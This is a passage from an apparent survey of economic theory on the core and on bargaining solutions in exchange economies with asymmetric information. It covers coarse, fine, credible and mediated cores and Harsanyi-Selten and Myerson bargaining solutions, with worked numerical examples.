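Members of a coalition share no information in the coarse core and can share all of it in the fine core. In *Communication, Credible Improvements and the Core of an Economy with Asymmetric Information* (Volij 1997), they can communicate only by repeatedly accepting or rejecting an alternative, and they update their beliefs after each round. They have an objection if they all keep accepting until it is common knowledge that they prefer the alternative.

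One of Volij's examples has three people and four states, and state 1 has occurred. Everyone accepts the alternative in the first round. Person 1 would have refused in state 4, so everyone can now rule out that state. Knowing this, person 2 would refuse in state 3, so a second unanimous acceptance rules out state 3. Person 3 would then refuse in state 2, so a third unanimous acceptance leaves only state 1, in which all three prefer the alternative.

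A coarse objection succeeds in this procedure without the coalition's members revealing any information, and any objection that succeeds is also a fine objection. Volij's core therefore contains the fine core and is contained in the coarse core. Like the fine core, it can be empty.

The insurance contract of 5, 2 and 2 is not in Volij's core because, in state a, Traders 1 and 2 both prefer an alternative that gives them 5.5 and 2.5 units. The alternative gives Trader 1 nothing in states b and c, so Trader 1 accepts it only in state a. Trader 2 learns the state from this acceptance but still prefers 2.5 units to 2.

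However, Trader 2 now also knows that they own 3 units and would do better to leave the coalition and keep them. Trader 1 cannot prevent this, because the pair owns 8 units and giving Trader 2 at least 3 leaves Trader 1 with at most 5. Volij calls an objection *internally consistent* if no smaller group within the coalition has an internally consistent objection to it. There is no internally consistent objection to 5, 2 and 2, so the contract is in Volij's *internally consistent core*, while the fine core excludes it only because of an objection that Trader 2 would abandon.

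Coarse objections do not have this problem. Volij proves that if any coalition has a coarse objection to an allocation, some coalition has an internally consistent one. Communication also does not change what the whole group can do, because no series of acceptances can make it common knowledge that everyone prefers another allocation to an interim efficient one. Communication matters only for coalitions of two or more people that leave someone out. With three or more traders, the internally consistent core and the coarse core can each contain allocations that the other excludes.

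### Offers that nobody can refuse

Lee and Volij propose another kind of objection, in which some members of the coalition learn from the offer. They divide the coalition into active members, who make a proposal, and passive members, who receive it. It must be common knowledge among the active members that they all gain. The proposal must also give each passive member more in every state than both the existing allocation and their own endowment. Passive members will then accept the proposal, whatever they infer from it. The *coarse+ core* is the set of allocations to which no coalition has this kind of objection, and it lies inside the coarse core.

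One example has two people, two goods and three equally likely states. Both people have utility min{x, y}, so they need the goods in equal amounts. Only person 2 knows the state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 owns | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Person 2 owns | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Person 1 would receive | (6, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | (6, 1) |
| Person 2 would receive | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) |

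The pair has no coarse objection to the endowments, because person 2 cannot gain in states 1 and 3. But in state 2, person 2 can propose the exchange in the table. Person 1 will realise that the state is 2, but will accept because the exchange benefits person 1 in every state.

The contract of 5, 2 and 2 passes this test too. A passive member must get more than they own, and in state a, Trader 1 cannot offer Trader 2 more than 3 units without falling below 5.

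To choose among the definitions, Lee and Volij look for the properties that single each one out. They show that the coarse core is the only solution with these three:

- In an economy with one person, it recommends everything that the person likes at least as much as what they can get alone.
- If it recommends an allocation for a whole group, it also recommends each subgroup's part of the allocation to that subgroup. This property is called *consistency*.
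- If an allocation is efficient and the solution recommends the corresponding part to every smaller subgroup, it recommends the allocation to the whole group.

Consistency requires a rule for how a subgroup's members can win outsiders' cooperation. Under the rule for the coarse core, it must be common knowledge among everyone involved that they all gain. If the subgroup must instead make the outsiders an offer they cannot refuse, the same three properties, together with efficiency, lead to the coarse+ core. Which core is right therefore depends on how people persuade each other as well as on the axioms.

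### Coalitions that change with the state

In the definitions so far, a coalition that objects has the same members in every state it considers. De Clippel instead assumes that at least two intermediaries compete by offering contracts. The intermediaries are uninformed and the traders all choose at the same time, so the traders learn nothing from the offers or from each other's choices. A trader may accept a contract with one piece of private information and refuse it with another, so an intermediary's customers can vary with the state.

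An allocation is in de Clippel's *type-agent core* if no intermediary could profit by offering an alternative. To profit, an intermediary must be able to supply those who accept its offer using only their own goods in every state, and have something left over in at least one state. De Clippel proves that the equilibrium outcomes of competition between intermediaries are exactly the allocations in the type-agent core.

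Suppose Trader 2 owns an object that they value at $1 and Trader 1 values at $100. Each trader also has $100. There are two equally likely states, which affect neither tastes nor endowments, and only Trader 1 knows which has occurred. De Clippel considers a contract under which Trader 2 hands over the object in both states, paying Trader 1 $98 in state 1 and receiving $100 in state 2. Trader 2 expects to end up with $101, the same as from not trading. This contract is in the fine core.

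An intermediary could offer to let both traders keep what they own if state 1 occurs. If state 2 occurs, the intermediary would buy the object from Trader 2 for $2 and sell it to Trader 1 for $3. Trader 2 would accept, since the expected value rises to $101.50. Trader 1 would accept only in state 2. The intermediary breaks even in state 1 and earns $1 in state 2, so the original contract is not in the type-agent core.

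In state 1, however, Trader 1 keeps the original contract after Trader 2 leaves, and somebody still has to deliver the object and the $98. De Clippel assumes that a regulator covers such deficits. Without this assumption, a trader might avoid a new contract for fear of being the only one to sign it. De Clippel notes that in one version of the game, any allocation acceptable to every type could then be an equilibrium.

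The type-agent core is also the ordinary core of the game in the existence proof if we allow every coalition of player-and-information pairs. More coalitions can object than in the coarse core, so the type-agent core lies inside it. Scarf's theorem still shows that the type-agent core is never empty. It includes the contract of 5, 2 and 2. It also includes the equal insurance that the informed outsider could disrupt, though the fine core excludes that insurance.

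### Large economies

When people negotiate ex ante, adding copies of each trader shrinks the core toward the allocations they could reach by trading at market prices. At the interim stage, the corresponding market outcome is Wilson's *constrained market equilibrium*, in which prices do not reveal the state and nobody can trade claims on states they know are impossible. The division into 5, 2 and 2 is an example.

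Serrano, Vohra and Volij (2000), in *On the Failure of Core Convergence in Economies with Asymmetric Information*, show that the coarse core need not shrink to such equilibria. Kamo (2011), in *Core Convergence with Differential Information*, describes their example. An informed trader owns 24 units of the first good and an uninformed trader owns 24 of the second. There are two equally likely states, which only the informed trader can distinguish. Both traders have utility ∜(xy), so receiving x units of each good gives a utility of √x. In the only constrained market equilibrium, each trader gets 12 units of each good in both states. But this allocation remains in the coarse core however many copies of each trader we add:

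| Units of each good | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | 15 | 8 |
| Uninformed trader | 9 | 16 |

To see why, consider a coalition with r informed members for every uninformed one. It owns 24r units of the first good and 24 of the second per uninformed member, which is as useful as 24√r units of each. For such a coalition, the only common-knowledge event is the set of both states, so every informed member must get the equivalent of more than 15 units in state 1 and more than 8 in state 2. If the uninformed members share the rest equally, each has an expected utility below

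½√(24√r − 15r) + ½√(24√r − 8r).

This expression is highest at r = 1, where it equals (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The uninformed traders already have 3.5, so they cannot all gain.

Informed partners are expensive in state 1 and cheap in state 2, so an uninformed trader would like fewer of them in state 1 and more in state 2. But a coarse objection requires the same members in both states. Serrano and colleagues attribute the failure to restrictions of this kind, because private information rules out many coalitions that could form if each type were a separate trader.

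An intermediary can form some of these coalitions. In an economy with two copies of each trader, de Clippel constructs an offer that attracts one uninformed trader in both states, one informed trader in state 1 and two informed traders in state 2. The uninformed trader gets the equivalent of 8.5 units of each good in state 1 and about 17.5 in state 2, which gives an expected utility of 3.55. If utilities are strictly concave and everyone owns some of every good in every state, the type-agent core shrinks to the constrained market equilibria as the economy grows.

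Serrano and colleagues find that convergence can also fail for the fine core, the private core, Volij's core and the coarse+ core. Replacing the constrained market equilibrium with a rational expectations equilibrium does not restore convergence, nor does using any other price equilibrium in which fully informed people choose the best bundle they can afford in the state that has occurred. The coarse core can also treat identical traders differently. Forges and Serrano call the coarse core too large and the fine core often too small, since the fine core can be empty even when price equilibria exist.

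Kamo restores convergence with a looser kind of price equilibrium, in which traders can shift income between situations they can distinguish. Suppose each good in the example costs 4 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. The informed trader's endowment is then worth 96 in state 1 and 72 in state 2. The bundles in the table cost 120 and 48, so the trader spends 24 more than the endowment is worth in state 1 and 24 less in state 2.

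Kamo proves that any allocation that stays in the coarse core no matter how many copies we add is an equilibrium of this kind. But a trader who already knows that the state is 2 has no reason to give up 24 in exchange for consumption in state 1. A trader would choose such a transfer only before learning the state.

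## Coalitions that negotiate with private information that is never revealed

In the previous section, coalitions could write a separate clause for each state because an enforcer would observe the state before delivery. If no enforcer ever observes it, a contract can depend only on what the players report. Both an agreement among all the players and any alternative that a coalition proposes must therefore give every type a reason to report truthfully. A definition of the core must also specify what the members of a coalition learn from each other's willingness to join.

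Requiring honesty limits both the agreements open to the whole group and the objections open to smaller coalitions. The core can be empty if this requirement hurts the whole group more than it hurts the smaller coalitions.

### The incentive compatible coarse core

Vohra's version of the coarse core assumes that the members of a coalition learn nothing from joining it. An incentive-compatible allocation x for all the players is in the *incentive compatible coarse core* if no coalition S has an alternative y with these properties:

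- y uses only the members' own goods and depends only on their own reports.
- No member gains by lying under y if the other members are truthful.
- Within some common-knowledge event for S, every type of every member prefers y, so that Uᵢ(y | tᵢ) > Uᵢ(x | tᵢ).

Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, list several cases in which this core is nonempty. These include well-behaved economies with only two traders, economies with linear utilities, and economies in which the other traders can always work out any one trader's type by pooling what they know, and so can always detect a single liar.

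### Three traders who cannot settle

Vohra showed in 1999, with an example of three traders, that the incentive compatible coarse core can be empty. A short calculation shows that it is also empty in the economy that Forges, Mertens and Vohra used to show that the ex ante core can be empty. As before, trader 1 owns one unit of good A, which trader 1 values at 2 in state 1 and at 1 in state 2. The two states are equally likely, and only trader 1 knows which has occurred. Trader 2 owns two units of good B, and trader 3 owns two units of good C.

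Any contract in the core must give the traders at least what they could get in smaller coalitions:

- Trader 1 can keep A, so neither type of trader 1 can end up with less than A is worth to it. Let g be the gain over this amount of whichever type gains more. Trader 1 then expects at least 1.5 + g/2 at the ex ante stage.
- Traders 2 and 3 can exchange one unit of B for one of C, which gives them an expected total of 4.
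- Traders 1 and 2 can swap everything they own in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Both types of trader 1 are then as well off as if they had kept A, and trader 2 expects 2.5. Trader 2 could pay trader 1 slightly more than g to agree to this, and so must expect at least 2.5 − g from the contract. The same applies to trader 3.

Traders 2 and 3 together therefore need at least 4 and at least 5 − 2g. With trader 1's share, the total must be at least 5.5 + g/2 and at least 6.5 − 3g/2, so it must be at least 5.75 whatever the value of g.

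The efficient plan, in which trader 1 exchanges A for one unit each of B and C only in state 1, would give them 6. But no payment can make trader 1 report the state honestly under this plan, because A is worth 1 more to trader 1 in state 1 than in state 2, while B and C together are worth only 0.4 more.

The traders can solve this problem by letting trader 1 keep 0.6 units of A in state 1. Trader 1's holdings after reporting state 1 are then also worth 1 more in state 1 than in state 2, and both types are willing to be honest if trader 1 pays 1.2 after that report. However, each unit of A is worth 3 to the others in state 1 and only 2 to trader 1, so the total falls by 0.6 in that state, or by 0.3 on average. No honest contract has a smaller loss, even with lotteries. The three traders can therefore achieve at most 5.7, less than the 5.75 they need, so every contract faces an objection from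 some coalition.

The result also affects stricter versions of the core. Coalitions that can communicate can still make every objection that requires no communication, and perhaps others. So whenever the incentive compatible coarse core is empty, every core that allows more communication is empty too. Forges and Serrano call this a real challenge to core theory.

### Trades that depend only on one's own type

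*Interim Core Concepts for a Bayesian Pure Exchange Economy*, co-written by Tatsuro Ichiishi, proves that the incentive compatible coarse core is nonempty in the "private information case", where a trader's net trade can depend on that trader's own type but not on what others report. This measurability requirement already makes individual lies useless if traders know their endowments and waste nothing, so the incentive constraints that caused the problem in the three-trader economy have no further effect.

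In that economy, traders 2 and 3 have no private information, so their net trades must be the same in both states. If nothing is wasted, trader 1's net trade must also be the same. Traders 1 and 2 can then achieve a total of only 2.9, compared with 4 before, while all three can still achieve 5.5. Suppose trader 1 keeps A, and traders 2 and 3 exchange one unit of B for one of C. Trader 1 expects 1.5 and the others expect 2 each. No coalition can improve on this, since traders 1 and 2 already expect 3.5 together.

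Measurability therefore makes the core nonempty by weakening the smaller coalitions more than the whole group, but it also rules out the contract worth 5.7, which the three traders could carry out if they sent reports. The paper also finds that a stricter concept, the incentive compatible interim core, can be empty even in the private information case. It gives a condition on how the effects of different combinations of types are related that ensures this core is nonempty.

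### When to believe a claim

Traders who can communicate may not want to limit themselves to common-knowledge events, as the coarse core requires them to. In the fine core, coalition members can pool their information, but they may not believe each other if nobody can verify what they say.

Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, discuss an example that can be adapted to the sale of a van. Suppose a van with a good gearbox is worth €6,000 to the seller and €9,000 to the buyer, but a van with a worn gearbox is worth nothing to either. Only the seller knows the gearbox's condition, and the buyer considers both conditions equally likely. If the gearbox is good, a sale at €7,500 benefits both, and the pair has a fine objection to not trading. But a seller with a worn gearbox would make the same offer, so the buyer would pay €7,500 for a van worth €4,500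 to them on average.

An offer can sometimes support the claim that comes with it. Dutta and Vohra give an example with three traders and three equally likely states. Each trader can tell only whether the state that shares their number has occurred. In that state the trader owns half a unit of each of two goods, and in the other states one unit of the first good. The two goods are perfect substitutes. One allocation in the incentive compatible coarse core gives trader 1 one unit, trader 2 two units and trader 3 nothing in state 1, and rotates these amounts in the other states.

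In state 1, traders 1 and 3 together own 2 units but receive only 1. Trader 1 can offer half a unit of the second good for 0.6 units of the first. Trader 3 does not know whether the state is 1 or 2, but knows that trader 1 would have none of the second good in state 2. Trader 3 can therefore infer from the offer that the state is 1, and ends up with 0.9 units instead of nothing. If there were only one good, trader 1 could make the same offer in state 2, when trader 3 is due to receive 2 units under the original allocation, so trader 3 would have no reason to believe that the state was 1.

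### The credible core

Dutta and Vohra turn this reasoning into a definition. Suppose a coalition S wants to replace x with y in an event E, which specifies which types of each member take part. Let Uᵢ(y | tᵢ, E) be the expected utility of type tᵢ given that the state is in E, and let Uᵢ(y, t′ᵢ | tᵢ, E) be the same type's expected utility from reporting t′ᵢ. The coalition has a *credible objection* if y satisfies three conditions:

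1. Every type that takes part gains: Uᵢ(y | tᵢ, E) > Uᵢ(x | tᵢ, E).
2. No type that takes part gains by imitating another that does: Uᵢ(y | tᵢ, E) ≥ Uᵢ(y, t′ᵢ | tᵢ, E). This is *incentive compatibility over E*.
3. No type that should stay out gains by imitating one that takes part: Uᵢ(x | tᵢ, E) ≥ Uᵢ(y, t′ᵢ | tᵢ, E). This applies only to types that the other members cannot already rule out.

The *credible core* is the set of incentive-compatible allocations to which no coalition has a credible objection. It contains the incentive compatible fine core, whose objections need not satisfy the third condition, and lies inside the incentive compatible coarse core.

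Whether the third condition holds often depends on a price. In another of Dutta and Vohra's examples, a seller owns an object that she values at zero. It is worth 10 or 5 to buyer 1 and 6 or 1 to buyer 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table describes two contracts in the incentive compatible coarse core. When buyer 1 has the high value, the seller and buyer 1 could both gain by leaving buyer 2 out and trading at a price in the last column.

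| | Gain that buyer 1 expects with a value of 10 | Revenue that the seller then expects | Prices that both would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | 4.5 | 5 | 5 to 5.5 |
| Second contract | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 5 |

Under the first contract, buyer 1 can offer 5.1. A buyer who values the object at 5 would never offer this much, so the seller can believe that buyer 1 has the high value. The objection is therefore credible, and the first contract is not in the credible core. Under the second contract, buyer 1 would have to offer less than 5. A buyer with the low value gains nothing from the contract and would make the same offer, so the objection is not credible. The second contract is in the credible core, although it is not in the incentive compatible fine core.

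The third condition has no effect if an enforcer can observe the state by the time of delivery. A contract could then apply to the van only if the gearbox is good, so a seller with a worn gearbox would gain nothing by signing. Serrano and Vohra show that a coalition's vote between two contracts leads to Wilson's fine core when types are verifiable and to the credible core when they are not. The delivery date therefore affects which claims people can believe during negotiation.

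### Objections as equilibria of a game

Serrano and Vohra derive the conditions for an objection from a game in which players vote on whether to keep an existing contract, the *status quo*. A neutral mediator proposes the alternative, so that the proposal does not reveal anything about a particular player. Forges and Serrano describe the most general version, which has these steps:

1. The players have already reported their types truthfully for the status quo. They cannot change these reports, which count only if the status quo remains in force.
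2. The mediator announces a plan, and the players report their types again, this time to the mediator.
3. The mediator uses the new reports to select a coalition, possibly at random, and privately invites its members.
4. Each member privately accepts or refuses. If all accept, they carry out the alternative. If even one refuses, the status quo remains in force.

The mediator has found an objection if the game has an equilibrium in which all the invited members accept with positive probability and at least one type gains. This leads to the conditions for a credible objection. Suppose the mediator always approaches the same coalition with the same alternative y, and let E be the event in which everyone accepts. A member's vote matters only if all the others accept, so each member compares y with x only in those states. The types that accept must be exactly the types that prefer y on this comparison.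 They must also be willing to report truthfully, which requires incentive compatibility over E.

A version of the revelation principle applies to these games, so a coalition that holds several rounds of discussion or has its members report before they vote cannot upset any more contracts than it could with a single vote and a single report. Members can therefore learn from each other's acceptance without the theorist having to decide in advance how much information they share.

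### What the mediator may do

The size of the core depends on the plans that the mediator can use:

| Core | Who receives an invitation | Whose reports can affect the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Credible core | One fixed coalition | Only its members' |
| Myerson's virtual utility core | A coalition that the mediator may choose at random | Only its members' |
| Serrano and Vohra's randomized mediated core | A coalition that the mediator may choose at random | Those of everyone who takes part in the plan |

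Each core in the table lies inside the one above it, because a mediator who can use more plans can upset more contracts.

Even without randomness, a mediator can do more than a coalition whose members decide independently whether to join. In an example by Serrano and Vohra, two traders have two types each, and the mediator approaches them unless both report their second type. Independent votes could not produce this pattern, because a trader of the second type would have to accept or refuse depending on the other's type. The traders also have no incentive to lie under this plan. A trader of the first type who claimed to be of the second would gain 0.0945 in one state but lose 0.095 in another, equally likely state.

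Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, lets the mediator choose the coalition at random. Serrano and Vohra adapt one of Myerson's examples, in which a seller owns one unit of a divisible good, and only the seller knows its quality. The two qualities are equally likely. The status quo is as follows:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Value per unit to the seller | 5 | 1 |
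| Value per unit to the buyer | 6 | 2 |
| Units sold | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total price | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| Seller's utility | 5.05 | 2.05 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.2 | −0.05 |

The mediator proposes a change only if the seller reports high quality. With probability 1/4, the mediator then invites the buyer and the seller to trade the whole unit for 5.2. With probability 3/4, the mediator invites only the seller, who keeps the good. The seller does not know whether the buyer has received an invitation.

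A high-quality seller expects 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.05 from this plan, the same as from the status quo. A low-quality seller who claimed high quality would expect 0.25 × 5.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.05, which is also no better than the status quo. A buyer who receives an invitation learns that the quality is high and gains 0.8 by accepting, compared with 0.2 under the status quo. The status quo is therefore in the credible core but not in the randomized mediated core.

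However, the buyer gains nothing from the plan as a whole. If the quality is high, the seller withdraws from the original sale three times out of four, and the buyer loses the gain of 0.2. The average gain is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as before. The definition does not count this loss because it treats uninvited people as if they still had the status quo. The objection also fails if every type that takes part must strictly gain. If a high-quality seller gained, a low-quality one would want to join too, and the mediator could not also satisfy the buyer.

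### When these cores are nonempty

Dutta and Vohra's example with two goods shows that the credible core can be empty even when the coarse core is not. Every allocation in its incentive compatible coarse core gives traders 1 and 3 together at most 4/3 units in state 1, although they own 2. Trader 1 can always offer trader 3 half a unit of the second good in exchange for an amount of the first that makes both better off.

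Suppose that people have a common prior and can transfer money, and that an extra unit of money is worth the same to them however much they have. Dutta and Vohra prove that any incentive-compatible allocation in the ex post core is then also in the credible core. Suppose some coalition had a credible objection over an event E. All its participating types would gain on average over E, so the coalition's total utility would also rise on average. It would therefore rise in at least one state, and the members could use money to share the gain in that state. This would give them an ex post objection, which contradicts the assumption that the allocation is in the ex post core.

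A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, produces such an allocation when each buyer knows their own value and the seller's value is public. Dutta and Vohra find others in markets for indivisible goods in which everyone knows the values on one side. But when a buyer and a seller both have private values, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that such an allocation may not exist.

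Myerson proves that a core of this kind is nonempty under different conditions. Types must be independent, people must be able to make side payments, and the game must have a balanced structure, which linear exchange economies have according to Forges and Serrano. The budget needs to balance only on average across states. Myerson adds that the agreement may have to offer severance payments to deter objections.

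Both results also apply to the randomized mediated core, so allowing more complicated objections does not make the core empty under either set of conditions. Forges and Serrano note that Myerson's proof does not depend on restricting whose reports the mediator can use, and that Dutta and Vohra's argument can be adapted.

### Large economies

The restriction on reports does matter when the economy grows. Kamishiro and Serrano (2008), in *Information Transmission and Core Convergence in Quasilinear Economies*, use the pairs of people from the discussion of the ex ante core, who each own 1.5 units of a good and 1 unit of money. One person in each pair values x units of the good at ln x and the other at 2 ln x, but only person 1 knows which is which. In the market equilibrium for each state, whoever values the good more buys half a unit from the other for half a unit of money.

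Kamishiro and Serrano add a payment of 0.05 from person 2 to person 1 in every state. They then add copies of the pair, each with its own independent state. The allocation with the extra payment stays in both the credible core and the virtual utility core however many copies they add, although it is not a market outcome.

Suppose there are two pairs, and person 2 values the good more in both. If person 2 from the first pair joined the second pair, the three could raise their total utility from 5.223 to 5.246. But this person does not know the state of the first pair. Without that information, the three can expect at most 4.994 together, less than the 5.029 they expect from the existing allocation.

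An unrestricted mediator can get the missing information from person 1 in the first pair. With very small probability, the mediator invites the first pair to keep its current trade and pay person 1 an extra 0.01. Otherwise, the mediator invites the coalition of three. Person 1 reports truthfully, hoping to receive the 0.01, and the mediator uses the report to form a coalition that excludes person 1.

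If no invitation arrives, person 1 assumes that the original trade will go ahead, but person 2 will already have left. Kamishiro and Serrano acknowledge that such "infeasible beliefs" are part of both Myerson's core and the randomized mediated core. If people realised what would happen when they were left out, person 1 would have good reason not to help the mediator.

With these objections, the core does shrink as the economy grows. Allocations in the randomized mediated core converge to the incentive-compatible allocations that are competitive equilibria in every state. Kamishiro and Serrano prove this for allocations that treat copies of the same person alike and give everyone a strict incentive to be honest, but they do not know whether equal treatment is necessary. They also show that every incentive-compatible allocation that is a competitive equilibrium in every state is in the core,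 whatever the size of the economy.

The same results hold without incentive constraints, so the difference comes from how information spreads between coalitions. *Equilibrium Blocking in Large Quasilinear Economies*, the published version of the paper, presents convergence as depending on how complex the coalitions' mechanisms are. The result offers one explanation of how prices could reflect private information, but it requires a mediator who can pass information between coalitions.

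### What a failed objection reveals

All three cores assume that a failed objection leaves the status quo unchanged. In Holmstrom and Myerson's two-player example, by contrast, a failed vote hurt player 1 because it revealed player 1's type and gave player 2 a reason to lie. If the players had already submitted binding reports, player 2 could not have used this information.

Serrano and Vohra justify the assumption in this way, and say that it greatly simplifies the analysis. But it also requires people not to think about later objections when they first report. Someone who expected the mediator to call might misreport to make the status quo worse for others, or refuse to report until the call came. Kamishiro and Serrano concede that with such foresight "one would arrive at a concept far afield from the core".

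In 1995, Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey made the opposite assumption, that players can use what a rejection reveals to manipulate the status quo. This can make players more reluctant to reject, as player 1's loss shows. Forges and Serrano see good reasons to explore such alternatives and suggest modelling the negotiations explicitly.

Akira Okada adapts Serrano and Vohra's objections for bargaining that takes place over time. Here the players can make the offers themselves, so an offer may reveal something about the player who makes it, which the neutral mediator was meant to prevent. The theorist then has to specify what players infer from unexpected offers, and the predictions may depend on these assumptions as well as on the order of moves.

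Defining an objection is harder still when outsiders' actions affect a coalition. According to Forges and Serrano, the members' incentives to be honest depend on what the coalition has threatened to do, but the threats it can commit to depend on what its members know. Omer Biran and Françoise Forges avoid this circularity by assuming that types are independent, that each player's payoff depends on no one else's type, and that coalitions commit ex ante. They find that the core is nonempty in standard first-price and second-price auctions. Doing the same for coalitions that form when their members already have private information remains an open problem.

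## Dividing the gains: bargaining solutions at each stage

When only two people can trade, the core contains every efficient contract that neither would refuse. A *bargaining solution* picks out one of these as fair, or as the likely result when both sides negotiate equally well.

*Values for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2002) gives an example in which a seller has no use for a good that the buyer values at $30 with probability 0.2 or at $90 with probability 0.8. Both care only about expected money. If they always trade, their average combined gain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = $78.

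If the parties negotiate ex post, the Nash bargaining solution splits the gain equally in each state, so the price is $15 or $45 and each side gains $39 on average. If they negotiate ex ante, it maximizes the product of their expected utilities, which also gives each side an expected gain of $39.

The ex ante solution does not determine the price in each state. If the state is verifiable at delivery, the parties can agree on a price of $15 for the low value and $45 for the high value. They could also agree on a flat price of $39, which requires no information about the buyer's value. A buyer who turns out to have the low value would then lose $9, but neither side knows the value when they sign.

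Risk aversion can make the ex ante and ex post solutions differ. In the laptop example by de Clippel and colleagues, the ex post solution gives the risk-averse chip supplier a third of the profit in each state. Ex ante, the profit averages $12 million, and the parties can remove the supplier's risk by paying it a fixed y million dollars. Maximizing (12 − y)√y gives y = 4, so the supplier receives $4 million in every state.

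### Weighing one type against another

At the interim stage, the buyer no longer has a single expected utility. A contract gives a gain of U₃₀ to a buyer with the low value and U₉₀ to one with the high value, and a bargaining solution has to weigh these against each other. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, multiply the gains of all the types, with each type's prior probability as its exponent. If the seller's expected gain is Uₛ, their solution maximizes

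U₃₀^0.2 × U₉₀^0.8 × Uₛ.

They maximize this product over the payoffs from certain stable equilibria of a particular bargaining game. According to de Clippel and colleagues, Myerson pointed out in 1979 that one could instead maximize it over all incentive-compatible mechanisms.

One argument for these exponents is that they keep the solution the same when we split a type in a way that doesn't affect the trade, as Harsanyi and Selten require. Suppose half the buyers with the high value are left-handed. We could then describe the buyer as having three types, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The product stays the same because U₉₀^0.4 × U₉₀^0.4 = U₉₀^0.8.

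If we maximize the product of the gains without exponents, the division depends on how we count the buyer's types. Suppose the state is verifiable and the price must be between zero and the buyer's value. Maximizing U₃₀ × U₉₀ × Uₛ gives the low-value buyer $30, the high-value buyer $45 and the seller $36. If we count left-handed and right-handed buyers as separate types, the high-value buyer's gain rises to $60 and the seller's falls to $24. With Harsanyi and Selten's exponents, the gains are $30, $40 and $40 whether or not we separate buyers by handedness.

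Harsanyi and Selten also require that if two priors lead to the same solution, any mixture of those priors lead to it too. Only the solution that maximizes Harsanyi and Selten's product satisfies this axiom, the previous one, and versions of Nash's axioms.

### An objection to the prior weights

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, proposes a solution based on three axioms. One of them, *probability invariance*, conflicts with these weights. It requires the solution to stay the same when probabilities and utilities change together in a way that does not affect anyone's decisions.

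For example, suppose the two values are equally likely, but a dollar gives the seller 0.4 units of utility when the buyer's value is low and 1.6 when it is high. If the seller receives x dollars in the first case and y in the second, the expected utility is

0.5 × 0.4x + 0.5 × 1.6y = 0.2x + 0.8y,

the same as before. The buyer already knows the value, so the change in probabilities does not affect the buyer's preferences either. Nobody has a reason to act differently, but Harsanyi and Selten's exponents change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5. With a verifiable state, the high-value buyer's gain falls from $40 to $30, and the seller's rises from $40 to $48, measured in the original units.

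The prior weights are easier to defend if we judge fairness ex ante, when the probability of a type is the chance of becoming that type. They appeal less to people who have always known their own type. Probability invariance also lets us apply Myerson's solution to people without a common prior. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that we can convert their problem into an equivalent one with a common prior.

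*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the prior weights to parties who can never meet, communicate or sign a contract because they live in causally disconnected parts of the universe. They cooperate because each party's choice is evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere, and the weighted Nash product could serve as a focal point. Treutlein considers the weights reasonable ex ante because a more probable type would be expected to occupy more of these parts of the universe, but notes that Harsanyi and Selten's axioms cover only two players and so do not apply directly.

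### A coin toss between dictators

Now suppose the parties negotiate when only the buyer knows the value, and nobody can verify it later. Each party would demand a certain contract if it could dictate the terms, as long as it left the other no worse off than with no contract. Under Myerson's *random dictatorship* axiom, if tossing a fair coin to choose the dictator is incentive-efficient, the coin toss is a solution.

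A buyer with this power would take the good for free, whatever its value. The seller would like to charge each type its full value, but a high-value buyer would then claim to have the low value. Salamanca explains in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* that the seller can do no better than to demand $90 and trade only with the high-value buyer.

| | Low-value buyer gains | High-value buyer gains | Seller expects | Average total |
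|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer dictates a price of $0 | $30 | $90 | $0 | $78 |
| Seller dictates a price of $90 | $0 | $0 | $72 | $72 |
| Fair coin | $15 | $45 | $36 | $75 |

The coin toss loses $3 of the possible $78 because a low-value buyer gets the good only half the time. But no incentive-compatible contract can make someone better off without hurting someone else. Let q be the probability that a low-value buyer gets the good. A high-value buyer who claimed the low value would gain U₃₀, plus an extra $60 whenever the good changed hands. Honesty therefore requires

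U₉₀ ≥ U₃₀ + 60q.

The average gain from trade is at most 72 + 6q, so

0.2U₃₀ + 0.8U₉₀ + Uₛ ≤ 72 + 6q.

By the honesty condition, 6q is at most 0.1(U₉₀ − U₃₀). Substituting this gives

0.3U₃₀ + 0.7U₉₀ + Uₛ ≤ 72.

The coin toss reaches the limit, since 4.5 + 31.5 + 36 = 72. Any contract that helped one type and hurt none would exceed this limit.

We happen to get the same outcome if we maximize Harsanyi and Selten's product over incentive-compatible contracts in which the seller never pays the buyer. The two solutions differ when the state is verifiable.

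### What an informed dictator would demand

In this example, both types of buyer would demand the same contract. A dictator's types can also disagree. Salamanca describes a good that is worth $5 to the seller and $10 to the buyer if its quality is high, or nothing to the seller and $5 to the buyer if it is low. Only the seller knows the quality, which the buyer thinks is high with probability 0.4. The seller could demand either of these plans:

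| Plan | High-quality seller gains | Low-quality seller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Always sell for $7, the buyer's average value | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Charge $10 after a report of high quality, but sell only half the time; charge $5 after a report of low quality | $2.50 | $5.00 |

The two types of seller prefer different plans. But if only a low-quality seller demanded $7, the buyer would infer that the good was worth $5 and refuse. Myerson therefore argues that both types should demand the plan that charges the buyer's full value. The buyer can accept this plan whatever the demand reveals about quality. Among the incentive-compatible plans that the buyer would accept before inferring anything from the demand, no other plan is better for one type of seller without being worse for the other. A plan with these two properties is a *strong solution*. Some problems have no strong solution, and it is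 then less clear what an informed dictator would demand.

### Extending the problem

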